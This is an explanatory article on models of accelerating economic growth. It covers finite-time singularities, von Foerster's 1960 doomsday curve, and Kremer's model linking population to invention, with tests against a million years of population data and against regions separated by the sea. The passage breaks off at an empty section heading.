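# Accelerating economic growth without superintelligence: models of population, ideas and machine labour

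## What does it mean for economic growth to reach a singularity?

Economic growth is the rise in the value of what an economy produces. Economists measure it worldwide by gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and standard models reproduce that steady pace. Over longer periods, growth has sped up. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took millennia. In some growth models, this acceleration arises from within the economy. When extended into the future, the equations of these models give infinite output at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

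Two feedback loops can produce this result. In the older one, more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. In the newer one, output pays for machines that do human work, and the machines raise output again. Neither loop needs superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work), because both increase the number of workers and thinkers, at roughly the ability people already have.

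Since output cannot really be infinite, the debate is usually about whether growth could pass a lower threshold. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also uses the term for growth an order of magnitude faster than today's, though the exact figure is a convention. Output growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, and increases almost fourteenfold in a decade.

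### The growth equation

Most of what follows rests on one equation, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces to a 1960 article that put the date of infinite population in November 2026, now past. Let y be the size of the economy (or of the population). Then

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount that y gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B. The constant s sets the general pace, and the scale exponent B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size already reached. If B is 0, the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

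For any B other than 0, and a starting size y₀, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s · B · t)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the bracket shrinks steadily as time t passes and eventually reaches zero. Since y is the bracket raised to a negative power, y becomes infinite at that moment. This happens after 1/(B · g₀) years, where g₀ is the growth rate at the start.

Take an economy that starts out growing at 1% a year, with growth compounding continuously:

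| Scale exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 69.3 years | 69.3 years | 69.3 years | never |
| B = 0.5 | 58.6 years | 41.4 years | 29.3 years | 200 years |
| B = 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | 100 years |

With B = 1, each doubling of the economy also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the economy completes infinitely many doublings in 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 years. *Financial bubbles* (2014) uses a cruder version in which a population's growth rate jumps only when a doubling is complete. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, for a total of 69.3 years.

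Hyperbolic growth is modest for most of the time before the singularity. When B = 1, the growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left. After fifty years, halfway to the singularity, growth is still only 2%. It passes 30% in year 97, when the economy is thirty times its original size, and all faster growth occurs in the last three years or so. When B = 0.5, growth reaches 30% in year 193, when the economy is nine hundred times its original size. An argument for explosive growth therefore needs the equation to hold until the economy is many times its original size, but not all the way to the singularity.

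Double-exponential growth is a middle case, in which the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year. If the growth rate again starts at 1% and rises by 2% of itself annually, it reaches 2% after 35 years, about 7% after a century and 30% after 170 years. Output becomes enormous but remains finite at every date. The growth rate here depends only on time, whereas in hyperbolic growth it rises with the size of the economy, which is itself accelerating. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, give a mechanical example. If robots can do all work, including building robots, and the number each can build in a year improves at a steady percentage rate, the robot population grows double-exponentially.

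The middle case also crosses the 30% threshold, so a model can imply explosive growth without having a singularity.

### What to make of the infinity

The economist Robert Solow, whose growth model of the 1950s is still the usual starting point, once made fun of such results. He said that a quantity passing any bound eventually is quite different from its passing "any stated bound before Christmas". This is a decisive reply to a literal forecast, but a weaker reason to throw out the equation. Economists use ordinary exponential growth every day, though it cannot go on for ever either, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) observe in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of their review. The important question is whether growth could resemble the curve for a while, before land, energy or some other limit takes hold.

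When a model predicts infinite output, it has left the range in which it works, because something it could safely ignore has become important. One such factor may be delay. The equation treats innovation as a smooth flow that spreads across the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. Roodman points out that such delays are enough to rule out infinite output, though output could still become very large.

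According to *Financial bubbles*, economists tend to discard models with a singularity because they want a solution at every date, while natural scientists are more used to treating a singularity as a signal. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, for example, fits runaway prices with a curve that reaches infinity at a set date. That date is the theoretical end of the episode, according to the paper, and the real end should come somewhat earlier because governments and central banks have to step in. Johansen and Sornette apply the same reasoning to population and economic output in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They obtain a date of about 2052, which they take as the sign of an abrupt change of regime.

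This inference is legitimate but limited. It gives a date by which the pattern must break, but not the pattern that will follow. The break can also come long before that date, as it did for population growth, which peaked around 1970, some eighty years before the fitted date. A slowdown decades before the singularity would satisfy the prediction, and so would a huge boom that stopped just before it. The date is also not robust, since halving B or the starting growth rate doubles the time until the singularity.

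Roodman concludes more broadly that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. In one of his simulations, the growing economy uses up natural resources faster than they renew, and explosive growth turns into collapse. Such models are better evidence that the growth rate will change than of how it will change.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Claims that a technology will "boost growth" can mean very different things. The mildest is a one-off rise in the level of output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published forecasts for AI. One, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a total of about 1.25% extra output over ten years; another is a total of 7%. These gains add 0.12% and 0.68% a year over the decade, then stop. An economy growing at its usual 2% or so would expand by about 23% in that time without AI, and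 by about 31% with the larger gain.

Even a small lasting rise in the growth rate has a much larger effect than a one-off gain. If growth rises from 2% to 4% a year and stays there, after a century the economy is fifty times its original size instead of seven times. The economy with the one-off gain is still only 7% larger than it would have been. Trammell and Korinek classify the Industrial Revolution as a lasting rise in growth, which took the global rate from near zero to over 2% a year.

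Finally, the growth rate may keep rising. In the earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Korinek divide this outcome into two types. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in the double-exponential case. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The 30% threshold doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because it measures the speed of growth and not the shape of the curve. An economy growing at a constant 30% would count as explosive even though its growth was only exponential. A Stone Age economy could be on a hyperbolic path for thousands of years while growing too slowly for anyone to notice. The outcomes are also hard to tell apart early on, because a one-off gain raises the measured growth rate while it is arriving, so a few years of fast growth are compatible with any of them.

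### The parts of a growth model

The growth equation describes acceleration but doesn't explain it. To explain it, economists model how output depends on inputs. They use a production function, a rule that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves produced by a given number of bakers, ovens and recipes.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs grow together. If someone builds a second bakery identical to the first and staffs it with equally good bakers, output doubles, which is an example of constant returns. The second bakery can use the same recipes, so nobody has to invent them again. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of that economist's Nobel-winning work, puts this at the centre of modern growth theory. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same recipe at once without using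 it up, whereas ovens, land and hours of work are rival because one person's use of them keeps others from using them.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second factory and another 100 workers raise the total to 4 trillion with the same design. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would make 6 trillion megabytes a year. Doubling all the inputs, including design work, triples output. Constant returns to objects (factories and workers) therefore imply increasing returns to objects and ideas together.

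Increasing returns lead to acceleration only if the inputs grow when output grows. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them. People are too in a subsistence economy, where more food keeps more children alive. Land is fixed, and human labour today counts as fixed for this purpose because richer societies have not gone on having more children. The share of income that goes to fixed inputs, called the fixed share (f), measures how much they hold growth back. If land earns a third of all income in a standard model, doubling every other rival input raises output by only 59%. If the level of technology doubles as well, output slightly more than triples.

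Roodman illustrates the loop with an imaginary economy that has no fixed inputs. It starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Twice the rival inputs at twice the productivity produce four units of output. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input gains four units and goes from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. After another generation, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49, but it never becomes infinite because each step takes a generation.

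Solow's model avoids this by keeping labour and technology out of the feedback loop. The modeller sets their growth rates from outside, and those rates determine the economy's long-run growth rate. As Roodman stresses, steady growth is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. The assumption may well hold for a particular century, but it is not evidence that growth must be steady.

To bring technology inside the model, economists add an idea production function, an equation for how research turns into new technology. The usual version, which Jones introduced in 1995, is

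dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, R the number of researchers and θ a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress; at λ = 0.5, it increases progress by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, as the microscope helped biology, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made, leaving harder ones.

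With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation again, with A in place of y and φ − 1 in place of B. Technology would reach a singularity by itself if φ were above 1, and would grow exponentially if φ were exactly 1. Trammell and Korinek note that the number of researchers has risen enormously while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. That would not have happened if φ were 1 or more, so φ appears to be below 1. In that case, a constant number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth in technology. For growth to accelerate, the number of minds working on new ideas has to rise too, and for most of history the only way to get more minds was to have more people.

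## How could more people make growth speed up?

The growth equation began as a theory of population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the model that biologists use for other species, in which the growth rate (births minus deaths per head) falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The population levels off in an S-shaped curve, as fruit flies do in milk bottles and bacteria do in petri dishes.

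People may be different because they communicate. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) compared a well-connected population to a single player in a game against nature. A larger population can cope with more kinds of hazard and live better. On this reasoning, a population's growth rate should rise with its size.

Suppose two islands have a million people each, and both populations grow at 1% a year. If the islanders never meet, the combined population also grows at 1%. As Roodman explains, exponential growth therefore doesn't require contact between people. If the islanders do meet and copy each other's improvements, the combined population may grow faster than either population did alone. With a scale exponent of 1, it would grow at 2%.

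### The doomsday curve

Solved for the population N, the equation of Von Foerster and colleagues is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ − t is the number of years left until the singularity, and K and k are constants. This is the growth equation with B = 1/k. The authors fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained a k of 0.99, which makes B just over 1, and a K of 179 billion. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. If k is rounded to 1, the result is easy to remember: world population is 179 billion divided by the number of years left.

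The fitted singularity was at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with a stated margin of error of five and a half years either way. That day is also von Foerster's birthday, and in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice a joke. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his co-authors chose the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

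When the date came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The formula gives roughly 50 billion for 2023, whereas *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) puts the actual figure at 8.06 billion. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. Even if the singularity were due in 2032, which is within the forecast's margin of error, there should already be about 30 billion people.

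The curve nevertheless held up for about three decades after publication, even though population growth peaked in the 1960s. This was possible because the population was already above the curve. The formula gives 3.3 billion people for 1970 and 5.0 billion for 1990, while the actual numbers were 3.7 and 5.3 billion, according to data the economist Michael Kremer collected for a 1993 paper. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Growth was already slowing by then, but the curve didn't catch up with the actual population until the 1990s.

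Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. He wanted birth control, and the paper proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, possibly by means such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. People then chose to have smaller families, so the failure of the predicted date is weak evidence about the first half of the argument, that larger populations innovate more.

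That half, however, lacked a mechanism. Von Foerster and colleagues observed that either people had always found the technology to feed themselves or they had always produced enough people to master their technology, but did not say which.

### Kremer's model

Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines both directions of cause in one model. It needs only three assumptions.

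The first concerns output. Let Y be output, A the level of technology, p the population and T the amount of land. With f for the share of income that goes to land, the production function is

Y = A · p^(1−f) · T^f

Land doesn't change, so Kremer sets it to 1. Dividing by the number of people gives income per person:

y = A / p^f

Income per person rises with better technology and falls as more people share the same land. If a third of income goes to land, doubling the population with the same technology cuts income per person by 21%.

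The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income is above some subsistence level ȳ, the population grows; when income is below it, the population shrinks. The population therefore settles where income equals ȳ:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/f)

Each 1% improvement in technology supports about 1/f per cent more people. When f, land's share of income, is one third, this means about 3% more people, and a doubling of technology supports eight times as many. Some versions of the model instead measure technology by the number of people it can support. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), for example, treats a rise from 10 million to 100 million people as a sign that technology also grew about tenfold. In Kremer's units, with f at one third, technology would only have to grow by a factor of 2.15 to support the same rise.

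The third assumption is about invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Since ideas are nonrival, everyone can use every invention, and a population twice as large makes technology grow twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g · p

Here g measures how inventive the average person is. The population grows 1/f times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of p = (g / f) · p

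This is the growth equation with B = 1, close to the exponent that Von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

Suppose technology, population and subsistence income all start at 1, land earns a third of income, and each unit of population raises technology by 10% per round. In the first round, technology rises to 1.10, and so does income per person. People can now feed more children, so the population grows to 1.33, at which point crowding has brought income per person back to 1. The larger population has more inventors, so technology rises by 13.3% in the second round.

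| Round | Rise in technology | Population afterwards | Rise in population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 13% | 1.94 | 45% |
| 3 | 19% | 3.29 | 70% |
| 4 | 33% | 7.74 | 135% |
| 5 | 77% | 43.1 | 458% |

If technology had risen by 10% in every round regardless of population, the population would have ended at 4.2 units instead of 43. Nobody in this economy is richer after five rounds than at the start, because population growth has used up every gain. Growth can therefore accelerate for a very long time without raising living standards.

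### When discoveries get harder

The third assumption probably overstates how productive research remains as technology advances. If technology grows at a rate of g · p, a given number of people will keep improving it at the same percentage rate, no matter how much they have already discovered. This corresponds to φ = 1 in the idea production function, but φ appears to be below 1.

A lower φ need not stop the acceleration, because the number of inventors in Kremer's model grows too. Using the whole population as the researchers in the idea production function, and applying the same Malthusian rule as before, gives

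growth rate of p = constant · p^B, where B = λ − f · (1 − φ)

Growth accelerates whenever B is positive. Suppose technology improves by 1%. The next 1% improvement then requires about (1 − φ)% more research, but the better technology also supports about (1/f)% more people. If the larger population increases research by more than the next improvement requires, growth speeds up.

If each unit of population in the example above adds a fixed 0.1 to technology instead of a fixed percentage, then φ = 0. The population grows by 33% in the first round, then by 41%, 53%, 74% and 115%. After five rounds it is 10.7, a quarter of the earlier figure, but its growth rate still rises every round.

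How much room the model has depends on the share of land. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping usually received less than half the crop and even very poor economies produce things other than food. A version that includes capital uses one tenth. The table shows B for both shares with no duplicated effort (λ = 1):

| φ | Land earns a third | Land earns a tenth |
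|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |

The last row uses a pessimistic modern estimate. Roodman cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the United States from 1930 to 2015, which implies a φ of about −2.1. If land earned a third of income, this rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas would just cancel the acceleration, while if land earned a tenth, most of the acceleration would remain. But it is far from clear that a figure from modern American research applies to the invention of ploughs and irrigation.

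Duplicated effort reduces B further, because it lowers λ and B falls by the same amount. But λ could exceed 1 because of specialisation, for example, or contact between inventors in cities. Kremer calculates that φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 would fit both modern growth and a historical B of 1, assuming that technology now grows at 2% a year and population at 1%, and that land earns a third of income. Those values require people to be somewhat more inventive in larger populations. If λ is only 1, B falls to 0.8, which still leads to a singularity.

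Accelerating population growth does not by itself prove that people were the cause. The formula also gives B = 1 if λ is 0 and φ is 4, in which case technology grows faster as it accumulates, regardless of the number of inventors. Kremer rejects this alternative because, if φ were 4, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made its growth rate eight times as high, and nothing like that happened. Kremer also finds it implausible that φ was 4 for most of history and dropped recently, since systematic science ought to have made it easier to build on earlier discoveries.

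### More inventors, or more need?

The idea that larger populations contain more inventors is older than the model. Roodman traces it to Kuznets, who pointed out in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960) that a growing population has a growing number of "geniuses", whose discoveries can benefit everyone. The economist Julian Simon developed the argument further in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size* (1980), which models invention as a chance meeting between potential inventors and the things around them that might give them an idea. Some forces in Simon's model enlarge the stock of available ideas and others deplete it, much as φ can be positive or negative.

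Ester Boserup, another economist, proposed a different link in 1965. She argued that crowding forces people to change how they farm. Farmers who leave land fallow for many years get their food with relatively little work. Shorter fallow periods feed more people from the same land but take more labour per unit of food. According to the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, Boserup concluded that farmers who can already feed their families have no incentive to intensify. Many known techniques therefore went unused for a long time, until the population had grown.

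If need drives innovation, as Boserup argues, higher incomes should slow it. Kremer objects that incomes and the pace of technological change have risen together. This is a strong objection for the last two centuries, but a weaker one for the long period when incomes barely moved. Boserup's examples are also mainly about adoption. Need can explain why a village takes up a known method, but someone has to discover it first, and a larger population makes that more likely. The two mechanisms could easily have worked together.

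The demographer Ronald Lee combined Malthus and Boserup in a mathematical model in 1988, and Kremer built on it. In both models, technology allows more people to live, and more people improve technology. But in Lee's equations, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology instead of doubling that rate. Roodman shows that the solution is double-exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity.

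The gap between the two forms widens greatly as the population grows. After ten doublings, a population is 1,024 times its original size. With B = 1, its growth rate is also 1,024 times the original. In a simple logarithmic version, where each doubling adds the original growth rate, it is only eleven times the original.

So whether the feedback between people and ideas leads to a singularity depends on how much an additional person contributes when there are already many. Lee's logarithmic form implies that going from one billion people to two billion helps no more than going from one million to two million. This is hard to reconcile with inventors each having an independent chance of success, so Kremer's form seems more natural. But if inventors duplicate much of each other's work, the truth could be closer to Lee's form.

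### Populous countries that invented little

When Kremer wrote, India and China had far more people than any Western country but produced comparatively little new technology. This seems to contradict the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something.

Part of Kremer's reply is that countries use each other's inventions. Belgium is rich, while Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) was poor although it had more people. Belgium didn't invent most of the technology it uses. It can use inventions from all over the world, so the population that matters for its technology is the world's. The two countries differ in their ability to use that technology, which depends on education and institutions. The model therefore applies to the world as a whole, or to regions that had no contact with one another. Among such regions, Kremer found that the larger ones had advanced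 further.

This reply explains why small countries can be rich, but not why people in some large ones invented so little. To explain that, Kremer drops the assumption that everyone is equally likely to invent something, and instead lets a person's inventiveness rise in proportion to income^δ. A larger population then has more potential inventors, but each is poorer and so less inventive. Total invention is proportional to p^(1 − f·δ).

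If a population doubles while technology stays the same and land earns a third of income, income per person falls by 21%. If inventiveness rises with the square of income, each person's chance of inventing something drops by 37%, but there are twice as many people, so total invention still rises by 26%. If it rises with the cube of income, the two effects cancel, and at higher powers the larger population invents less. In the version with capital and a land share of one tenth, the effects cancel at the seventh power.

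Even a very high δ would leave the long-run acceleration intact. In the Malthusian loop, better technology lets population grow until income falls back to subsistence. Inventiveness per person therefore stays the same from one century to the next while the number of people increases. This reasoning doesn't apply to extra births caused by a government policy or a change in taste, because those births lower income first. Kremer accepts that they could reduce innovation, so the model is not an argument for promoting them.

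These replies are reasonable, but they make the model harder to test. A poor, populous and uninventive country is no longer evidence against it, and almost any pattern across countries today could fit it. Long histories and regions that were cut off from each other provide better tests.

One such comparison goes against the model. In a preliminary draft, *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) argues that sub-Saharan Africa had more people than Eurasia or the Americas for most of human history, yet took up farming later than any other region. Birchenall also compares sub-Saharan Africa with the Americas after farming began. Both have a long north–south axis and lacked suitable animals to domesticate, and the African population was larger. But there were no large cities south of the Sahara when Europeans arrived, while Teotihuacán in Mexico had been among the world's ten largest cities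 in the year 400. Birchenall suggests that early success can lock a region into its existing technology, so that less advanced regions leap ahead in the next revolution.

The evidence for Africa's larger early population comes from genetic diversity, which is greater in populations that have been large, but also in populations that are old. Birchenall concedes that current methods cannot separate the two effects, so the objection is suggestive but not decisive. It weakens the claim that the largest population will lead at any given time more than the claim that the world's total pool of inventors matters.

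### Lost knowledge and slow births

In Kremer's basic model, nobody forgets an invention. If knowledge, tools and skills decay, a small population may lose them as fast as it creates them, and more people can make growth speed up only once invention outpaces loss. Roodman simulates two economies in which output is reinvested in technology, capital, skills and population, all of which decay. The economies' starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differ by about 0.3%, yet one stagnates for a long time and then grows explosively, while the other stays poor.

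The assumption that fails most clearly in modern times is that population adjusts at once to better technology. This is a fair approximation when technology improves slowly. If technology grows by 0.1% a year and land earns a third of income, population growth of 0.3% a year absorbs the whole gain. But if technology grows by 1% a year, population must grow by 3% to keep income at subsistence, and Roodman puts the highest rate world population growth has ever reached at 2.1%. Even at that rate, income per person would rise by 0.3% a year.

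Kremer's full model therefore predicts that a successful loop eventually makes people richer. It also assumes, in line with the evidence on fertility, that population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. Once incomes are high enough, better technology no longer speeds up population growth, so the feedback that made the loop accelerate ends. If φ is below 1, long-run growth in technology then depends on how fast the population is growing, not on how large it is. With Kremer's values of φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, a population growing at 1% a year sustains 2% annual growth in technology. If the population stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero.

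## Does population history fit the model?

According to Kremer's model, a world with twice as many people should grow twice as fast. If technology instead improved at a steady pace, the growth rate would be the same at every population size. Kremer tested the model on a million years of world population estimates and on regions that rising seas had separated for about ten thousand years.

### A million years of growth rates

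Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with its average growth rate over the period. Most of the figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). In a straight line fitted to the 37 points, each additional billion people goes with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires.

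| Data | Periods | Slope | Standard error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, main series | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 92% |
| World, weighted by length of period | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 62% |
| World, after 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 91% |
| World, evenly spaced periods since 200 BC | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 | 85% |
| World, Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 | 98% |
| World, Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 | 98% |
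| World, Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 | 82% |
| Europe | 22 | 1.55 | 0.315 | 55% |
| China | 22 | 1.21 | 0.413 | 30% |
| India | 22 | 4.08 | 0.480 | 78% |

The slope is positive in every row and at least twice its standard error. Weighting gives longer periods more influence because an average over many years is less noisy. It lowers the fit from 92% to 62% because the short modern periods, which contain most of the variation in growth, get less weight. The slope for evenly spaced periods is higher because each lasts about two centuries, during which growth speeds up. The regional slopes are probably higher because each region has only a fraction of the world's people but can use inventions from elsewhere. Because regions share inventions, their slopes are not independent tests of the model.

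The standard errors make the result look more precise than it is. They are reliable only if the errors in different periods are unrelated. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when they are unrelated, is 1.10 for the main series and 0.84 for the weighted one, so a period of unusually fast growth tends to follow another. The 37 periods therefore contain less information than 37 independent observations would. Kremer suspects a break in the series around 200 BC, and allowing for that break and another in 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73.

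Kremer also checked whether the relationship existed before the Industrial Revolution, by repeating the test on data up to successive dates. In the weighted version, population is a significant predictor at every date after 4000 BC. In the unweighted version, it loses significance during the decline of the Roman Empire, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again in 1600–1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty coincided. The model leaves out such disasters, so these results are not strong evidence against it.

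Showing that population caused the acceleration is harder. Today's population is the result of all past growth, so if growth sped up for any reason, a large population and fast growth would tend to coincide. Kremer replies that few other variables rise in the right way. The calendar year, for example, explains almost nothing, because it rises steadily while growth rates rose sharply. But a variable that grows exponentially with time can displace population in the regression if its growth rate is chosen to fit.

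People themselves also changed over the period. The main series starts with *Homo erectus*, and *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) notes that brain volume has since risen from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. In a model by Collins and two colleagues, larger populations produce more mutations, some of which make people more inventive. Evolution therefore contributes to the model's early acceleration, but its share shrinks as the population grows. These biological changes are a reason to put less weight on the earliest periods, though not on the last few thousand years.

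### Where the fitted line leads

If the slope of 0.524 had held from 1960, when about 3 billion people were alive, the population would have become infinite in about 2023. Starting from the 1990 population gives 2026, the same year as von Foerster's doomsday. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both calculations depend heavily on the decades around 1950. Earlier starting points give very different dates:

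| Start | Population | Growth on the fitted line | Recorded growth | Infinity, from this start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.0045% | about AD 37,700 |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.03% | 0.14% | about AD 2820 |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% | about AD 1120 |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% | 1949 |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% | 2012 |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% | 2023 |
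| 1990 | 5.33 billion | 2.79% | 1.23% | 2026 |
| 2026 | 8.30 billion | 4.35% | 0.83% | 2049 |

Each recorded growth rate is the average from that date until the next estimate, except that the 1990 rate is the average up to 2026 and the last rate is for 2026 alone. In 1000 BC, the population was growing five times as fast as the line implies. This hardly affects the fit, because the gap is only 0.11 percentage points, whereas the gap in 1960 is 0.43 points. The regression therefore matches modern growth closely, but its estimates of ancient growth can be several times too high or too low.

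Kremer also estimated the scale exponent from the data instead of fixing it at 1. The estimates range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the sample ends in 1960 or 1980. All of them imply hyperbolic growth, but Kremer advises caution because quite different exponents fit almost equally well.

The relationship no longer holds. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that growth had fallen below 1% a year by 2020. For 2026, INED's *All countries*, which uses the United Nations' 2024 projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion and growth of 0.83%. That is about 69 million more people a year, whereas the fitted line implies 361 million. The UN expects the population to peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

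Kremer's full model allows population growth to slow once people become rich enough, so the slowdown since the 1960s doesn't refute it. The simple version describes the period before that slowdown, and extrapolating it further gives a wrong forecast.

### Regions separated by the sea

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five regions started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones would have had more inventors. They should therefore have been more advanced by 1500, shortly after Columbus restored contact.

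| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 | People per km² | Way of life in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | the most advanced technology |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | hunting and gathering, with fewer kinds of tools |
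| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 | the last inhabitants had died out |

The four inhabited regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if land area made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. This evidence avoids the main weakness of the world series because it compares places at a single date instead of two quantities that both rise over time.

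The 1-in-24 figure is evidence against chance, but not against other advantages of large regions. A larger landmass probably has more varied climates and more plant and animal species that people can domesticate. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) found that countries whose regions had more such species took up farming earlier, and that earlier farming led to denser populations in 1500. The Old World may therefore have been ahead because it had better crops and animals rather than more inventors. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

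Britain and Japan are also useful cases because their climates differ less from those of the nearby mainland. Kremer reports that Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from Europe around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. This is good evidence that contact with a larger population helps, though it doesn't show that the mainland was inventive because it was populous.

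Kremer also predicted each population's density, with much less success. For the model to match the Old World's density in 1500, growth must rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, over six times the slope from the world series. Even then, the model predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated 0.36. Kremer shows that assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region would raise the prediction to about 0.2. But his estimate for the Americas in 1500 is at the low end of the published range, and a higher one would widen the gap again.

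The predicted densities are 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania. If land earns a third of income, these densities imply that Australian technology should have been only about 3% better than Tasmania's. If Tasmania's shorter list of tools is accurate, it therefore needs some explanation beyond slower invention.

Henrich proposes in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that a small, isolated population can lose skills. By his account, Tasmanians lost technologies including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs over about 8,000 years. Vaesen (2016) compared Henrich's model and a related one with archaeological and ethnographic evidence, and concluded that population size is a doubtful explanation for tool complexity in general. Other critics, cited in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, point to small populations that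 kept highly complex technologies.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools and went on to make more complex things, such as clothes and canoes. It also describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive rounds only when people saw one earlier participant's work, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. We can learn little from such small groups about inventions across a continent, but the experiment shows that access to more ideas does not always lead to better results.

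The ranking is much weaker evidence for the model if Tasmania's technology was not clearly behind Australia's. Without Tasmania and Flinders Island, only three regions remain, and their ranking would match the order of land area by chance one time in six.

### More people or richer people?

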